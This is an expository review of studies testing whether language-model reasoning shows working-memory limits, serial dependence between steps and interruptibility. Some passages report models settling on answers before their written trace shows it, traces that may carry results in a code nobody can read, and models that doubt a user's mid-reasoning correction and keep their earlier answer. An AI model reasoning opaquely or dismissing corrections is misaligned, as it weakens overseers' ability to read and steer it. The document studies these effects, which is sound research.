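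The last two tests in the table measure control rather than memory. In the flanker task, participants press one key if the middle letter of a string is X or C and another if it is B or V, ignoring the other letters. In a string such as BBCBB, the outer letters correspond to the wrong key. People respond more slowly to these strings but still get nearly all of them right. The models scored between 40% and 60%, where guessing would give 50%.

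De Langis and colleagues interpret this as poor attentional control, but the models may have had trouble locating the middle letter. When all the letters call for the same response, a model can succeed without identifying the middle one. A third kind of string, such as KKCKK, where K has no assigned response, would help distinguish the two explanations. Models should do well on these strings if their errors come from conflicting letters, but should still struggle if the errors come from failing to locate the middle.

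In the Wisconsin card sorting task, the participant sorts cards by colour, shape or number, and learns only whether each choice was right. The rule changes without warning every 10 to 15 cards. Most models did no better than picking one of the three rules at random each time, which gives about 33%.

The researchers then told the models to keep the current rule after a correct answer and try a different one after an error. A player who followed this advice exactly would make about two errors per rule change and get nearly 90% right. The models' best score was 52%. The strategy requires remembering only the previous choice and its feedback, so a small memory does not easily explain this failure.

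The pattern of errors is less certain than the low accuracy. In the 2026 results, the models kept using the old rule after a change on only 2% to 9% of cards under the human-style instructions. *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025) reported 31% to 50% for the same six models.

People with larger working memories tend to have better control. De Langis and colleagues found no such relationship in the six models they tested. With so few models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.8 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed one. The models' low scores on the control tasks are stronger evidence than the lack of a correlation.

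The researchers also tested reasoning models from two families, Llama and Qwen. Written reasoning helped most on the flanker task, where accuracy on conflicting strings rose from 47% to 91% for Llama and from 64% to 98% for Qwen. Written reasoning lets a model count to the middle letter, so this improvement fits either explanation of the original failure. It also helped the weaker models on backward digit span, though they still made errors, and it did not help on reading span.

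On card sorting, the Llama reasoning model did no better than the original. Qwen3-8B reached 53% with strategy advice, compared with 39% for Qwen2-7B. These are different models, so the improvement may not come from reasoning. Many traces also reached the 30,000-token limit without an answer.

### Interference from outdated information

Card sorting and n-back both require the participant to stop using information that was correct a moment ago. Psychologists call the difficulty of doing this proactive interference. For example, someone who has changed their telephone number several times may recall an old one when asked for the current one.

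Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, built a version of this for language models. The model reads a stream of updates to 46 categories. For example, the current value of "visual art" might change from Braque to Pollock and then to Basquiat. At the end, the model has to give the latest value in each category. As the number of updates per category rose from 3 to 400, accuracy followed roughly this pattern:

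accuracy = *a* − *b* × log(number of updates)

On this pattern, accuracy falls as much from 4 updates to 40 as from 40 to 400. At low and moderate loads, the models' errors were mostly older values from the same category, as expected from interference. At high loads, the models increasingly gave values that had never appeared.

More updates also make the prompt longer, so Wang and Sun ran a version that kept the length almost constant. All 46 categories received the same number of updates, but they varied how many categories the model had to track and report. Llama 4 Maverick got nearly 100% right with two categories and less than 5% with all 46. The score is the share of individual values that were correct, so the drop doesn't come just from having more chances to make a mistake. The longer answer could still explain part of the drop, since a model that reports 46 values writes the later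 ones after a long list of its own earlier ones.

Telling a model to forget the old values barely helped, and sometimes moved its errors to the values just before the instruction. Adding a fake exchange to the prompt, in which the model seemed to have already answered a question about the earlier updates, worked much better. Gemini 2.0 Flash then did as well after 150 updates as it normally did after 30 to 45.

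Reasoning did not solve the problem either, and it improved accuracy in only one of four comparisons between a reasoning model and a similar model without reasoning. These tests ended in May 2025. They covered at most about 100 updates because the reasoning models used up their output allowance on longer streams. The results may therefore understate what current reasoning models can do.

### Which limit resembles the human one?

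Three limits can lower a model's accuracy: the context has a maximum length, similar items can interfere with one another, and a single forward pass can perform only a limited number of dependent steps.

Context length does not explain the results above. In Wang and Sun's tests, models with more parameters resisted interference better, but models with longer contexts did not. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) found a similar gap between capacity and context length when they asked 205 models to count identical items, such as a repeated letter separated by commas. The median model lost count after 50 items and the best after 627. When they failed, the models had used a median of only 0.045% of their context. Across release years, the median count rose 1.6-fold, while context lengths grew about 80-fold.

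The limit on serial computation appears when a model has to follow objects through a series of swaps, because each swap starts from the result of the one before. Dai and Fan compared 13 models with reasoning on and off. Reasoning increased the number of swaps that 12 of them could follow, and the median improvement across the group was 4.6 times. This would be expected if writing down the positions spares the model from working through the whole series in one pass. People, by contrast, can take as many steps as a long calculation needs if they have enough time, but they lose track of the intermediate results.

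Counting does not fit neatly into any of the three. Dai and Fan tested 77 models with reasoning on and off. The median change in counting capacity was zero, although reasoning used a median of 224 times as many tokens. They suggest that a written total helps little here because the items look alike, so the model cannot identify the last item counted. One weakness of their test as a measure of capacity is that a larger count always means a longer prompt. The symbols also affect the result, since one model could count to 89 when commas separated the items but only to 19 with section signs.

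Dai and Fan also combined counting with a second task, as psychologists do to test for a shared capacity. Following a chain of links reduced Claude Sonnet 5's counting capacity to 67% of its usual level, while unrelated material of similar length reduced it only slightly. In Gemini 3.7 Flash, the largest reduction was to 81%, which was not clearly different from the effect of extra material. Most of the other combinations had no clear effect, so the evidence for a general shared capacity is weak.

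Interference is the closest match to the human limit. According to one influential account of working memory, people fail because items compete when they try to use them, and lures in the n-back task cause the same kind of error in people and models. In Gong's experiments, removing the competing items improved performance, which adds evidence about the mechanism. But psychologists still disagree about why human capacity is limited, so the strength of the comparison depends on whether the interference account is correct.

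Wang and Sun cite human studies in which recall of the latest item gets worse at first and then levels off as outdated items accumulate. The models they tested kept getting worse, in many cases until they got almost nothing right. People seem to discard old associations in a way that these models did not.

### Varying the load without changing the length

A better experiment would vary how many items a model must track while keeping the prompt and the answer the same length. It could use a list of several hundred updates, each turning one of 32 switches on or off. The instructions would label every switch "track" or "ignore", so the prompt would be equally long whether the model had to track one switch or 16. At the end, the model would say whether any tracked switch was on. Exactly one tracked switch would be on in half of the trials and none in the other half, so guessing would score 50%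 on average at every load. This is a version of the visual search task used to measure the search slope.

Accuracy could fall with the number of switches even if the model had no capacity limit, because it would have more opportunities to make a mistake. Suppose it correctly reads a single switch as off with probability *p*. If its mistakes are independent, then on trials where all *k* tracked switches are off:

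expected accuracy = *p*ᵏ

If the model handles each switch correctly 98% of the time (*p*) and its mistakes are independent, its expected accuracy is 92% for four switches and 72% for 16. If it got only 55% right with 16, the switches would be interfering with one another. On a graph of the logarithm of accuracy against the number of switches (*k*), independent mistakes give a straight line, and a capacity limit gives a steeper fall.

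The experimenters would run the same model with and without a trace and compare each slope with the one expected from independent mistakes:

| Without a trace | With a trace | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Steeper than expected | As expected | Immediate answers have a capacity limit, and writing relieves it |
| Steeper than expected | Steeper than expected | Written reasoning has a capacity limit too |
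| As expected | As expected | Mistakes accumulate, but the items do not compete |

The second row would be the best evidence that a chain of thought meets the capacity criterion.

To test whether interference causes a steep slope, the experimenters would independently vary how many outdated entries had turned a tracked switch on, while keeping the prompt the same length. If the slope got steeper with more of these entries, interference would be the likely cause. They would also need to score unfinished traces separately, because a model that runs out of tokens has failed to answer but may not have reached its capacity limit.

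## Serial ordering: filler tokens, shuffled steps and answers reached early

A person adding a column of numbers aloud meets the criterion of serial order if a slip in one running total changes every later total. If the person were reciting the totals from memory, the words would come in the same order, but a slip in one total would not affect the later ones. Similarly, a chain-of-thought trace meets the criterion only if step *k* + 1 depends on the result of step *k*.

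This is easier to test in language models than in people, because researchers know how many layers a forward pass has and can change an intermediate result to see what happens next.

### Why some problems need written steps

Suppose that five cards lie in a row, A B C D E, and a list of instructions rearranges them:

| Instruction | Row afterwards |
|---|---|
| Swap the first two cards | B A C D E |
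| Move the first card to the end | A C D E B |
| Swap the first two cards | C A D E B |

The order of the instructions matters. Swapping the last two makes the row end as B C D E A. Mathematicians call each rearrangement a permutation, and carrying out a list of them is called composing permutations.

A model that has to answer in one forward pass does not need a separate layer for every instruction. It could merge neighbouring instructions into pairs, then merge the pairs, and so on, which takes three rounds for eight instructions and ten for 1,024. But the number of rounds grows with the list, while the number of layers is fixed. With a long enough list, the model runs out of layers, unless some faster method works in a fixed number of rounds. Complexity theorists believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

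The formal version uses TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve for inputs of any length, if the number of components grows no faster than some power of the input length. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a 2026 overview, notes that essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰. If the conjecture is right, composing permutations of five items is outside TC⁰.

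Writing out the row after each instruction removes the problem, because the next forward pass needs only the latest row and one more instruction. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe this in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* as resetting the depth of an intermediate result to zero. They prove that a transformer can simulate any circuit with *T* components in *T* written steps, by writing one component's output at each step.

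The benefit depends on how many steps the model may write. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, give these results for an input of *n* tokens:

| Number of written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log *n* | Slightly more at most, with no known problem for which the steps help |
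| Proportional to *n* | Anything a finite-state machine can do, including the card problem |
| Up to any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems an ordinary algorithm can solve in polynomial time |

The positive results depend on assumptions. Merrill and Sabharwal assume an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified network, with numerical precision that grows with the length of the text. Li and colleagues keep the precision constant but allow different weights for each input length. Both proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them or that any particular model uses its trace this way.

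Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on the permutation problem. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, the chance level for five options, but the models solved the problem when they wrote out the partial results. The written results also gave the models more to learn from during training, so the researchers trained other models to predict the same partial results at the input positions, without writing them down and rereading them. These models did not solve the problem well. On addition modulo 7, where partial sums can be grouped in any order, the same training was enough for lists of moderate length, even in shallow networks.

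None of this says how long a list has to be before a real model needs to write. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, put an upper limit on the serial computation that fits between one written token and the next. They count the longest chain of simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the limit is:

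depth ≤ 11,322 + 20 × log₂(number of tokens)

At the model's maximum text length, the limit is 11,662 serial operations, and doubling the text adds only 20. Each operation is much smaller than a step of reasoning, since adding up a thousand numbers takes a chain of ten. Even so, the model could do a fair amount of serial work within this limit without writing it down.

Other designs could allow more. DiffusionGemma produces text by revising many tokens over repeated passes. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts the model's limit at 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if its intermediate states are unreadable, but only 1.1 times if people can read them.

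### What meaningless tokens can do

A trace gives a model both extra forward passes and written results. To separate their effects, researchers replace the trace with filler tokens, such as a row of dots. Lanham and colleagues found that dots did not help the model they tested, which suggested that the benefit of a trace came from its written content.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, found tasks on which dots do help. In their main task, 3SUM, the model reads a list of items made of digits and decides whether it contains three items whose digits in each position add up to a number ending in 0. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three items qualify, because their first digits add up to 10 (1 + 7 + 2) and so do their second digits (0 + 3 + 7).

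The researchers trained a four-layer transformer with 34 million parameters from scratch on 10 million examples. With six items of three digits each, the model learned the task with or without dots. With 12 items, the model with dots got 100% right. The model that answered immediately got 66%, which the researchers describe as near chance, even though it had trained for five times as long.

In their other task, 2SUM-Transform, the model counts pairs that add up to zero, but the digits have been shifted by amounts that appear only at the end of the input. The best runs scored 79% without intermediate tokens, 94% with filler and 95% with a chain of thought.

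The models learned to use the dots only with a particular kind of training, in which half of the 3SUM examples contained dots and half contained a written chain listing the sum of every pair. For the list above, the chain is 11, 74, 28, 83, 37, 90. Each sum depends on two items from the question and on none of the other sums, so the model could work out all six at once. Pfau and colleagues explain how dots could replace the chain. Each dot would compute one pair in one layer, the next layer would check whether a third item completes the pair, and the answer position would check for a success.

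Dots therefore let the model do more calculations in parallel, but not a longer sequence of dependent ones. A dot contains no result for a later pass to read, so the model still has to compute the answer from the question within the same four layers. In theory, a transformer with any reasonable number of dots stays inside TC⁰.

When Pfau and colleagues trained models on dots alone, accuracy stayed at about 71% on 14-item problems, no better than answering immediately. They also trained models on serial chains, which checked the second digits of a triple only if the first digits added up to zero. In eight of nine runs, these models could not use dots, and the ninth model barely needed them.

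Some newer models benefit from filler tokens without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) gave DeepSeek V3 small systems of equations in which each unknown depended on an earlier one. It solved 31% when it answered immediately and 61% with filler. Kimi K2 improved from 18% to 36%. Because the steps depend on each other, the models might seem to be using the filler for serial computation.

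However, Brauer and colleagues conclude from the activations that computation over filler looks more like an ordinary forward pass spread over several positions than like written reasoning. When DeepSeek V3 answered immediately, the intermediate values appeared one after another in successive layers at the answer position. With 25 dots, the values appeared in the same layer order but were spread across the dots. With a written chain of thought, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. The dependent steps were few enough to fit within the model's layers.

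The filler also affected the answer. Replacing the stored activations at the dots with those from a matched problem changed the answer in 35% of cases. The model gave the other problem's answer in only 6% of cases, so most of the changes were errors.

A written reasoning trace may improve accuracy through extra parallel computation, so the improvement is evidence of serial order only if the trace outperforms filler of the same length. On 2SUM-Transform, the chain of thought outperformed the filler by less than two percentage points.

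### Training on shuffled and irrelevant steps

If later steps use earlier ones, the order of the steps should matter to a model that learns from traces. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this by training copies of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, on 4,618 reasoning-model traces that they had altered in different ways. They then gave the copies four sets of mathematics problems.

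| Traces used for training | Average accuracy | Accuracy on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 16.7% |
| Correct traces | 66.3% | 40.0% |
| Traces that reach wrong answers | 63.1% | 30.0% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% | 30.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% | 0.0% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% | 23.3% |
| All steps deleted, leaving the final solution | 49.5% | 13.3% |

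Shuffling the steps removed all of the average gain from training, while wrong answers and many wrong digits removed less than half of it. The researchers conclude that models learn from the structure of a trace rather than from the content of its steps. But performance collapsed when all digits were replaced, so that conclusion has limits. Some of the smaller differences are uncertain because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points.

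The experiment altered the training traces, but each trained model then wrote its own. A model that already knew arithmetic could learn to check its work from a trace with wrong digits, then use the right digits in its own checks. Shuffling shows that order matters for learning this habit, but it doesn't show that any step in the new traces depended on the step before.

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid, using traces from A*, a standard search algorithm. Each step of a trace either adds a cell to a list of places to explore or marks a cell as explored, and a program can check every step. A step is legal only if the earlier steps allow it, so a valid trace has the kind of order that the criterion requires.

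One model trained on correct traces solved 80% of new mazes of the type it had trained on, and 98% of the traces it produced for those solutions were valid from beginning to end. But the answers did not depend on valid traces. A second model was trained on the same mazes, each paired with the trace from a different maze. It solved 83%, though none of its traces were valid for the maze it was solving. A model trained without traces solved 10%.

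The gap was larger on mazes with loops, where the model trained on correct traces solved 56% and the one trained on swapped traces solved 89%. Reinforcement learning then raised the first model's solve rate to 89%, while the share of its correct solutions with valid traces fell from 81% to 43%.

A small number of errors could produce that large fall, because one illegal step makes a whole trace invalid. A trace of 4,000 tokens has about 800 steps, so if a model made one illegal step per thousand, only about 45% of such traces would be valid. The success of the swapped traces is stronger evidence, because a search of the wrong maze contains no intermediate results for the right one.

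The two studies don't necessarily conflict, although shuffled steps did harm and swapped traces did not. A swapped trace is still a complete search with its steps in order, whereas shuffling breaks up that order. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistency matters more than correctness. Their models may also have used the irrelevant traces as filler.

The tokens may also have carried useful results in a form that nobody can read. *State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes between the information that tokens carry from one forward pass to the next and the English meaning a reader finds in them. The maze experiment rules out serial reasoning in the steps as people would read them, but not serial reasoning in a hidden code.

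### Answers reached before the trace states them

If a model's answer is already fixed when it starts writing, the answer cannot depend on the steps that follow. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for early answers in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They tried to predict the model's final choice at each point in a trace in three ways. They trained a probe, a small classifier, on the model's activations, cut the trace short and made the model answer immediately, and used a different model to classify whether the trace so far had settled on an answer.

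The results depended on the type of question. On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, the probe and the forced answer were accurate from the start, long before the trace gave the answer away. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved at similar rates. The researchers measured the gap between the rate at which the probe improved and the rate at which the reader of the trace did:

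| Model | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

A gap near zero means the written reasoning and the model's internal state moved towards the answer together. That was true of DeepSeek-R1 on the hard questions, but much less so of GPT-OSS. Stopping each trace once the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. Larger models reached their answers earlier. On MMLU-Redux, the probe for a 1.5-billion-parameter model started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace.

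The steps in a trace can still be serially ordered when the model reaches its answer early. A mathematician who already knows a theorem is true can still write a proof in which each line depends on the one before. The probe shows that the model reached the answer before writing the steps, which is unsurprising for a question that requires recalling only one fact.

In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), a probe predicted with 76% accuracy, after four tokens of reasoning, whether the model would eventually succeed. This does not show that the model already had its answer, because the probe may have detected that the problem was easy, which a model could represent before solving it.

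Arithmetic gives a clearer test because the intermediate values are known. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) re-examines a study of problems in which one unknown depends on another. Before the chain of thought began, a probe could read the intermediate value 50.5% of the time and the answer 17.9% of the time. Within the chain, it could read them 95% to 100% of the time. These results fit with the model doing most of the computation while writing.

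The re-examination found no sign that the chain used a value computed earlier, but one of its tests was unreliable. This test swapped activations between problems to see whether the answer changed. It later failed its positive control, a case in which the model was known to use the value and the swap should have had an effect. Its negative result is therefore weak evidence that the chain did not use the earlier value.

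### Swapping a value partway through

A direct test is to change a written value and check whether later steps use the new one. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) did this for the multiplication of two four-digit numbers. Changing one intermediate number often changed the later steps and the final answer to match, as changing a variable would in a computer program.

Models don't always follow the altered text. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) altered reasoning across tasks of varying difficulty, using 28,584 continuations. The models reached the right answer on easy tasks despite the damage, but on hard tasks they followed the written chain even when it was wrong. Difficulty accounted for nearly all of the variation the analysis could explain, and the kind of damage for less than 1%. The pattern was weaker in a model with reasoning training.

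A model can also ignore a changed step because its trace contains the same information elsewhere. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that the researchers learned little from altering single steps, and attributes this to redundancy. A useful swap test therefore needs problems in which each result appears only once.

The card problem suits this well. The model would start with a row of five cards and a list of instructions, and would write only the new row after each instruction. Partway through, the experimenter would replace the latest row with a different one and let the model continue. In the example at the start of this section, the second instruction leaves A C D E B. Suppose the experimenter changes this to D C A E B. The last instruction swaps the first two cards, so a model that uses the written row will write C D A E B, while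 one that has worked out the result some other way will write C A D E B.

The main measure would be:

follow rate = (swaps after which the next row fits the new value) ÷ (all swaps)

There are 120 possible rows, so a model would rarely match by luck. Two different rows always stay different when the same rearranging instruction is applied to both, so a swapped value can never disappear, as it would in arithmetic if the next step multiplied by zero.

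The experimenters would score the final row separately from the next one. If the next row followed the swap but the final row did not, the model would be writing a serial trace but getting its answer some other way. They would also separately count traces in which the model detected the swap and recalculated, because checking a step against the instructions is different from ignoring it.

Two control tasks would make the results easier to interpret. In the first, the prompt would contain the new row and only the remaining instructions, so the model would have to use that row. If it failed, a low follow rate in the main test might only mean that it was bad at moving cards. In the second, every instruction would apply to a fresh row given in the question. The trace would be just as long, but no line would depend on the one above it, so a swap should have no effect on the next line. A model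 that still followed the swap would be copying from the line above even though the task didn't require it.

The lists would range from two to several hundred instructions, and each model would also answer immediately and after filler as long as the trace. Short lists may fit within a forward pass, so a model could solve them while ignoring the swap. The clearest evidence for serial order would come from lists that a model solves with written steps but fails both when it answers immediately and when it answers after filler, and on which both the next row and the final row follow the swapped value.

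## Interruptibility: stopping a model and correcting it while it reasons

In a common version of the stop-signal task, people press a left or right key to match the direction of an arrow, but must withhold the press if a cross, the stop signal, replaces the arrow. Researchers can't directly observe how long stopping takes, because a successful stop produces no key press that they could time.

Logan and Cowan (1984), in *On the Ability to Inhibit Thought and Action*, treat the stop-signal task as a race between two processes. An arrow starts the process that leads to a key press, and a stop signal starts another that cancels it. If the stopping process finishes first, the person does not respond; otherwise, the action will "run on to completion". The theory covers thoughts as well as movements, and the signal can also be a mistake that the person notices.

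The race model makes it possible to estimate the stopping time from the responses that people do make:

stopping time = (time at which the stopping process finishes) − (average delay of the stop signal)

Verbruggen, Aron and colleagues (2019), in *A consensus guide to capturing the ability to inhibit actions*, explain how to estimate the time a person takes to stop a response. Suppose a person responds to an arrow on 200 trials without a stop signal, and fails to stop on 45% of the trials with one. The stopping process then finishes after the fastest 45% of responses and before the rest, at about the time of the 90th fastest response. If that response came 420 milliseconds after the arrow, and the signal came 200 milliseconds after the arrow on average, stopping took 220 milliseconds.

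People who expect a signal tend to slow down and wait for it, which makes the estimate unreliable. Verbruggen and colleagues therefore recommend giving the signal on only a quarter of trials and varying its delay. The computer lengthens the delay after each successful stop and shortens it after each failure, until the person stops about half the time.

The estimate also assumes that the two processes do not affect each other. Verbruggen and Logan (2015), in *Evidence for capacity sharing when stopping*, found that the processes interfere with each other when people have to tell different signals apart. This is relevant to language models because a model has to read a correction to know what to do with it.

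Stopping is a less reliable sign of controlled processing than Shiffrin and Schneider supposed when they held that automatic processes run to completion. Logan found that professional typists, whose typing is highly automatic, could stop partway through a word. According to *A new paradigm and computational framework to estimate stop-signal reaction time distributions*, they were equally likely to stop at any point in a word or sentence. In later experiments, people practised a sequence of key presses for three hours. The sequence came to need less attention, but their stopping times did not change. Logan (2015), in *The Point of No Return*, describes a point of irrevocable commitment even in deliberate actions. Since people can also stop some automatic skills, a model's failure to stop on request would be more informative than its success.

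### Three kinds of interruption

"Interruptible" can mean that an outside program can halt the model, that the model stops itself when it receives a signal, or that it continues correctly after receiving new information.

Stopping a model from outside tests only a trivial version of the criterion. In *Selective Reasoning for Typed Decision Models* (2026), a controller read intermediate answers while a model was reasoning and cancelled the rest of the trace once it accepted one. It cancelled 369 traces on 768 questions, and each matched the model's uninterrupted trace up to the point of cancellation. The average time fell by 34%, while correct answers fell only from 654 to 652. The model received no signal to respond to, so the result is not evidence of whether the model meets the criterion.

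A test of whether a model can stop itself has to get the stop signal to the model. A standard model reads nothing new while it writes, so software has to pause it, add the signal to the context, and start it again. Yakushev, Babina and colleagues (2025), in *Asynchronous Reasoning*, contrast this with people, who can listen and think at the same time. They changed how existing reasoning models track token positions so that the models could think, take in new input and write an answer simultaneously, without further training. A model's inability to receive a signal while writing therefore comes partly from how people run it. A fair test should measure how long the model takes to stop after the signal enters its context.

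Continuing after new information is harder than stopping, because the model has to drop the steps that the information makes wrong and keep those that are still right. Psychologists study a simple version of this in humans with stop-change tasks, in which people cancel one response and make another.

### Cutting into a trace

*Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (Wu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2026) tested the second and third abilities in open models from five families. Its main results come from Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2, which have 8, 20 and 24 billion parameters. The problems came from GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH-500 (harder mathematics), the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, and LiveCodeBench (programming).

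The researchers first let a model write its full trace for a problem. They then cut the trace after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length, inserted an interruption, and let the model continue. There were three kinds:

| Interruption | What the researchers inserted | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Hard stop | The marker that ends the reasoning, in some runs followed by the start of a formatted answer | Answer immediately |
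| Request to hurry | A statement that the user wants an answer as soon as possible | Finish its reasoning quickly |
| Update | A correction to the problem | Answer the corrected problem |

Instructions at the top of the context told the model what kind of interruption to expect. For a cut at a fraction *X* of the trace, the researchers measured:

*A*(*X*) = probability that the final answer is correct

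*L*(*X*) = number of tokens the model writes after the interruption, including the answer

Suppose a model normally writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning and a 50-token answer. At *X* = 0.3, it has 750 tokens left to write. If it receives a hard stop there and writes a 500-token answer, *L*(0.3) is 500. The answer is ten times its usual length, but the model still writes a third less from that point on than it would have without the stop.

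After hard stops, accuracy mostly rose with the share of reasoning the models had completed. On some tasks, though, Magistral did slightly better when its reasoning was cut off late than when it was allowed to finish. On AIME, hard stops made almost no difference to the three main models' accuracy on the problems with the shortest full traces. They also reduced accuracy little on the problems with the longest traces, which the models often got wrong anyway. These results fit the early-answer tests of whether answers depend on the written steps, but they do not show whether a model stops when signaled to.

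The lengths of the final answers are more relevant. On AIME and LiveCodeBench, early hard stops often led to longer answers, up to ten times the usual length. The models had closed their reasoning but continued it in the answer, which Wu and colleagues call leakage. In programming problems, the leaked reasoning often appeared in code comments, which the computer ignores when it runs the program. In one answer, a model used comments to try out a rule for identifying essential roads in a network, found a counterexample, wrote that it was stuck, and tried again.

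Forcing the models to begin a formatted answer shortened their responses to math problems but made them less accurate. It had little effect on programming problems, where the models could still reason in code comments.

### Requests to hurry

Qwen and GPT-OSS usually wrote less after a request to hurry, while the length of Magistral's output changed little. When the request came 90% of the way through the trace, models sometimes wrote more than they would have without it, because they spent tokens discussing the request.

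Hurrying cost little accuracy on easy problems, but up to 30% on hard ones. Wu and colleagues attribute up to 80% of this loss to what they call panic, in which a model ends its reasoning almost immediately after the request. They count a case as panic if the model uses less than 1% of its remaining context before it stops reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B had the highest rates of the three main models:

| Point at which the request arrived | Panic on AIME | Panic on LiveCodeBench |
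|---|---|---|
| 10% of the trace | 27.2% | 5.0% |
| 30% | 30.5% | 8.3% |
| 50% | 18.8% | 7.1% |
| 70% | 11.1% | 6.0% |
| 90% | 4.6% | 4.9% |

Changing the threshold to 0.5% or 2% left the rates almost the same. The threshold also matched human judgement in 90% of 50 sampled cases.

In one example of panic, GPT-OSS was asked for the probability that a prize-winner in a lottery has won the grand prize. Of the 210 possible draws, 115 win a prize and one wins the grand prize, so the answer is 1/115. GPT-OSS had already found the 115 when the request arrived. It ended its reasoning in the next sentence, repeated the calculation in its answer, and wrote 1/105.

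By the standard of a stop-signal task, the model did well, even though the word "panic" suggests a failure of control. The inserted text called for an answer without delay, and the model stopped reasoning almost at once. It made a poor choice about how much accuracy to give up for speed, but that doesn't show that its reasoning is hard to interrupt, just as a person who stops typing in the middle of a word doesn't show that typing is hard to interrupt.

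### Corrections partway through

To test updates, Wu and colleagues altered each mathematics problem and then inserted a correction that restored the original. One altered problem describes a triangle with two sides of length 10 and a third side of prime length, and asks for the smallest possible perimeter, which is 22. The update changes the two sides to 8, allows any whole number for the third, and asks for the largest perimeter, which is 31. A model that ignores the update will therefore give a recognisably wrong answer.

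The programming updates were similar, though some also supplied test cases or corrected the starter code. Because the updates restored well-known problems, the researchers checked whether models were recalling the original answers. The models almost never gave those answers when they received the altered problems without updates, which shows that they were reading the altered versions. But an update could still trigger recall of a problem seen in training. If that made the updates easier to follow, the results understate how difficult it is for models to use a correction.

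Accuracy fell by up to 60% when updates arrived late. At the 30% cut, about 80% of the errors involved what Wu and colleagues call self-doubt, in which the model questions the update and continues with the original problem. In one trace, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the update but suggested that the user might have made a mistake, and eventually kept its earlier answer of 82 because this "seems consistent". GPT-OSS showed very little self-doubt. GPT-5 classified these cases and agreed with the researchers on 88% of a sample of 50.

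The researchers then added a short passage after the update, written as if the model were confirming that the update came from the user and preparing to revise its reasoning. This prompt guidance removed the loss on GSM8K and MATH-500. It reduced the loss on AIME but did not eliminate it, and Qwen remained fragile on programming problems. A paraphrase of the passage worked equally well.

With guidance, most models also used fewer tokens in total than if they had started again. For GPT-OSS on programming problems, accuracy stayed about the same whether the update came early or late, and the total reasoning never exceeded 110% of its usual length. Even a late update added little, so the model must have reused some of its earlier work.

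Larger models handled some kinds of interruption better, but not others. Among Qwen models with 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters, the smallest leaked the most and handled updates poorly even on school arithmetic. Size did not clearly affect how they handled requests to hurry. In the GPT-OSS family, the 120-billion-parameter model leaked less than the 20-billion one but panicked more often, in about 53% of cases compared with 31%.

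Training or prompting models to reason more briefly may not help either. Wu and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B with Chain of Draft, which makes a model write very short steps. After a hard stop at 30%, the model's answers to programming problems were still more than six times their usual length. On AIME, it panicked in 13.1% of cases, compared with 3.8% with ordinary reasoning.

### Running to completion or an unfamiliar format

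Leakage may not be an automatic process, although it resembles one that runs to completion after a stop signal. It was common on hard problems and after early cuts, when the model had not yet found the answer. In mathematics, preventing it lowered accuracy, so the extra reasoning was useful. An automatic process should continue whether or not it is useful, but the models seemed to continue because the problem was unfinished.

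Reasoning that continues after the answer is better evidence of automaticity. When forced to answer an age problem immediately, Qwen3-1.7B wrote 12, then added an unrequested step-by-step explanation that ended in 24. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model's training to reason step by step took precedence even after it had answered. This resembles a habit that continues regardless of the current goal, but they describe it only in the smallest of the three models.

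The hard stop is also an unusual signal. It ends the reasoning section and starts the answer section, where models often explain their solutions anyway. A model that has never had its reasoning cut off 10% of the way through may continue reasoning in its answer. Updates are even more unusual because they appear in the middle of text that the model otherwise wrote itself.

Several results support the second interpretation, that the models fail because the format is unfamiliar. Prompt guidance added no information about the problem, but it restored accuracy on the easier tasks. Updates also worked better in an ordinary user message than inside the trace without guidance, but slightly worse than inside the trace with guidance. *SteerSearch* (2026) similarly found that search models trained only on single queries did worse when the same questions arrived in pieces during the search. A lack of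 practice with interruptions could explain this, but questions may also be harder to answer in pieces.

An unfamiliar format can't fully explain the results. Wu and colleagues repeated some tests with Qwen3-8B, cutting only at the ends of paragraphs, and found the same pattern, so breaking off the trace mid-word can't be the only cause. A gap also remained on AIME even with guidance, and there the model had more reasoning to revise.

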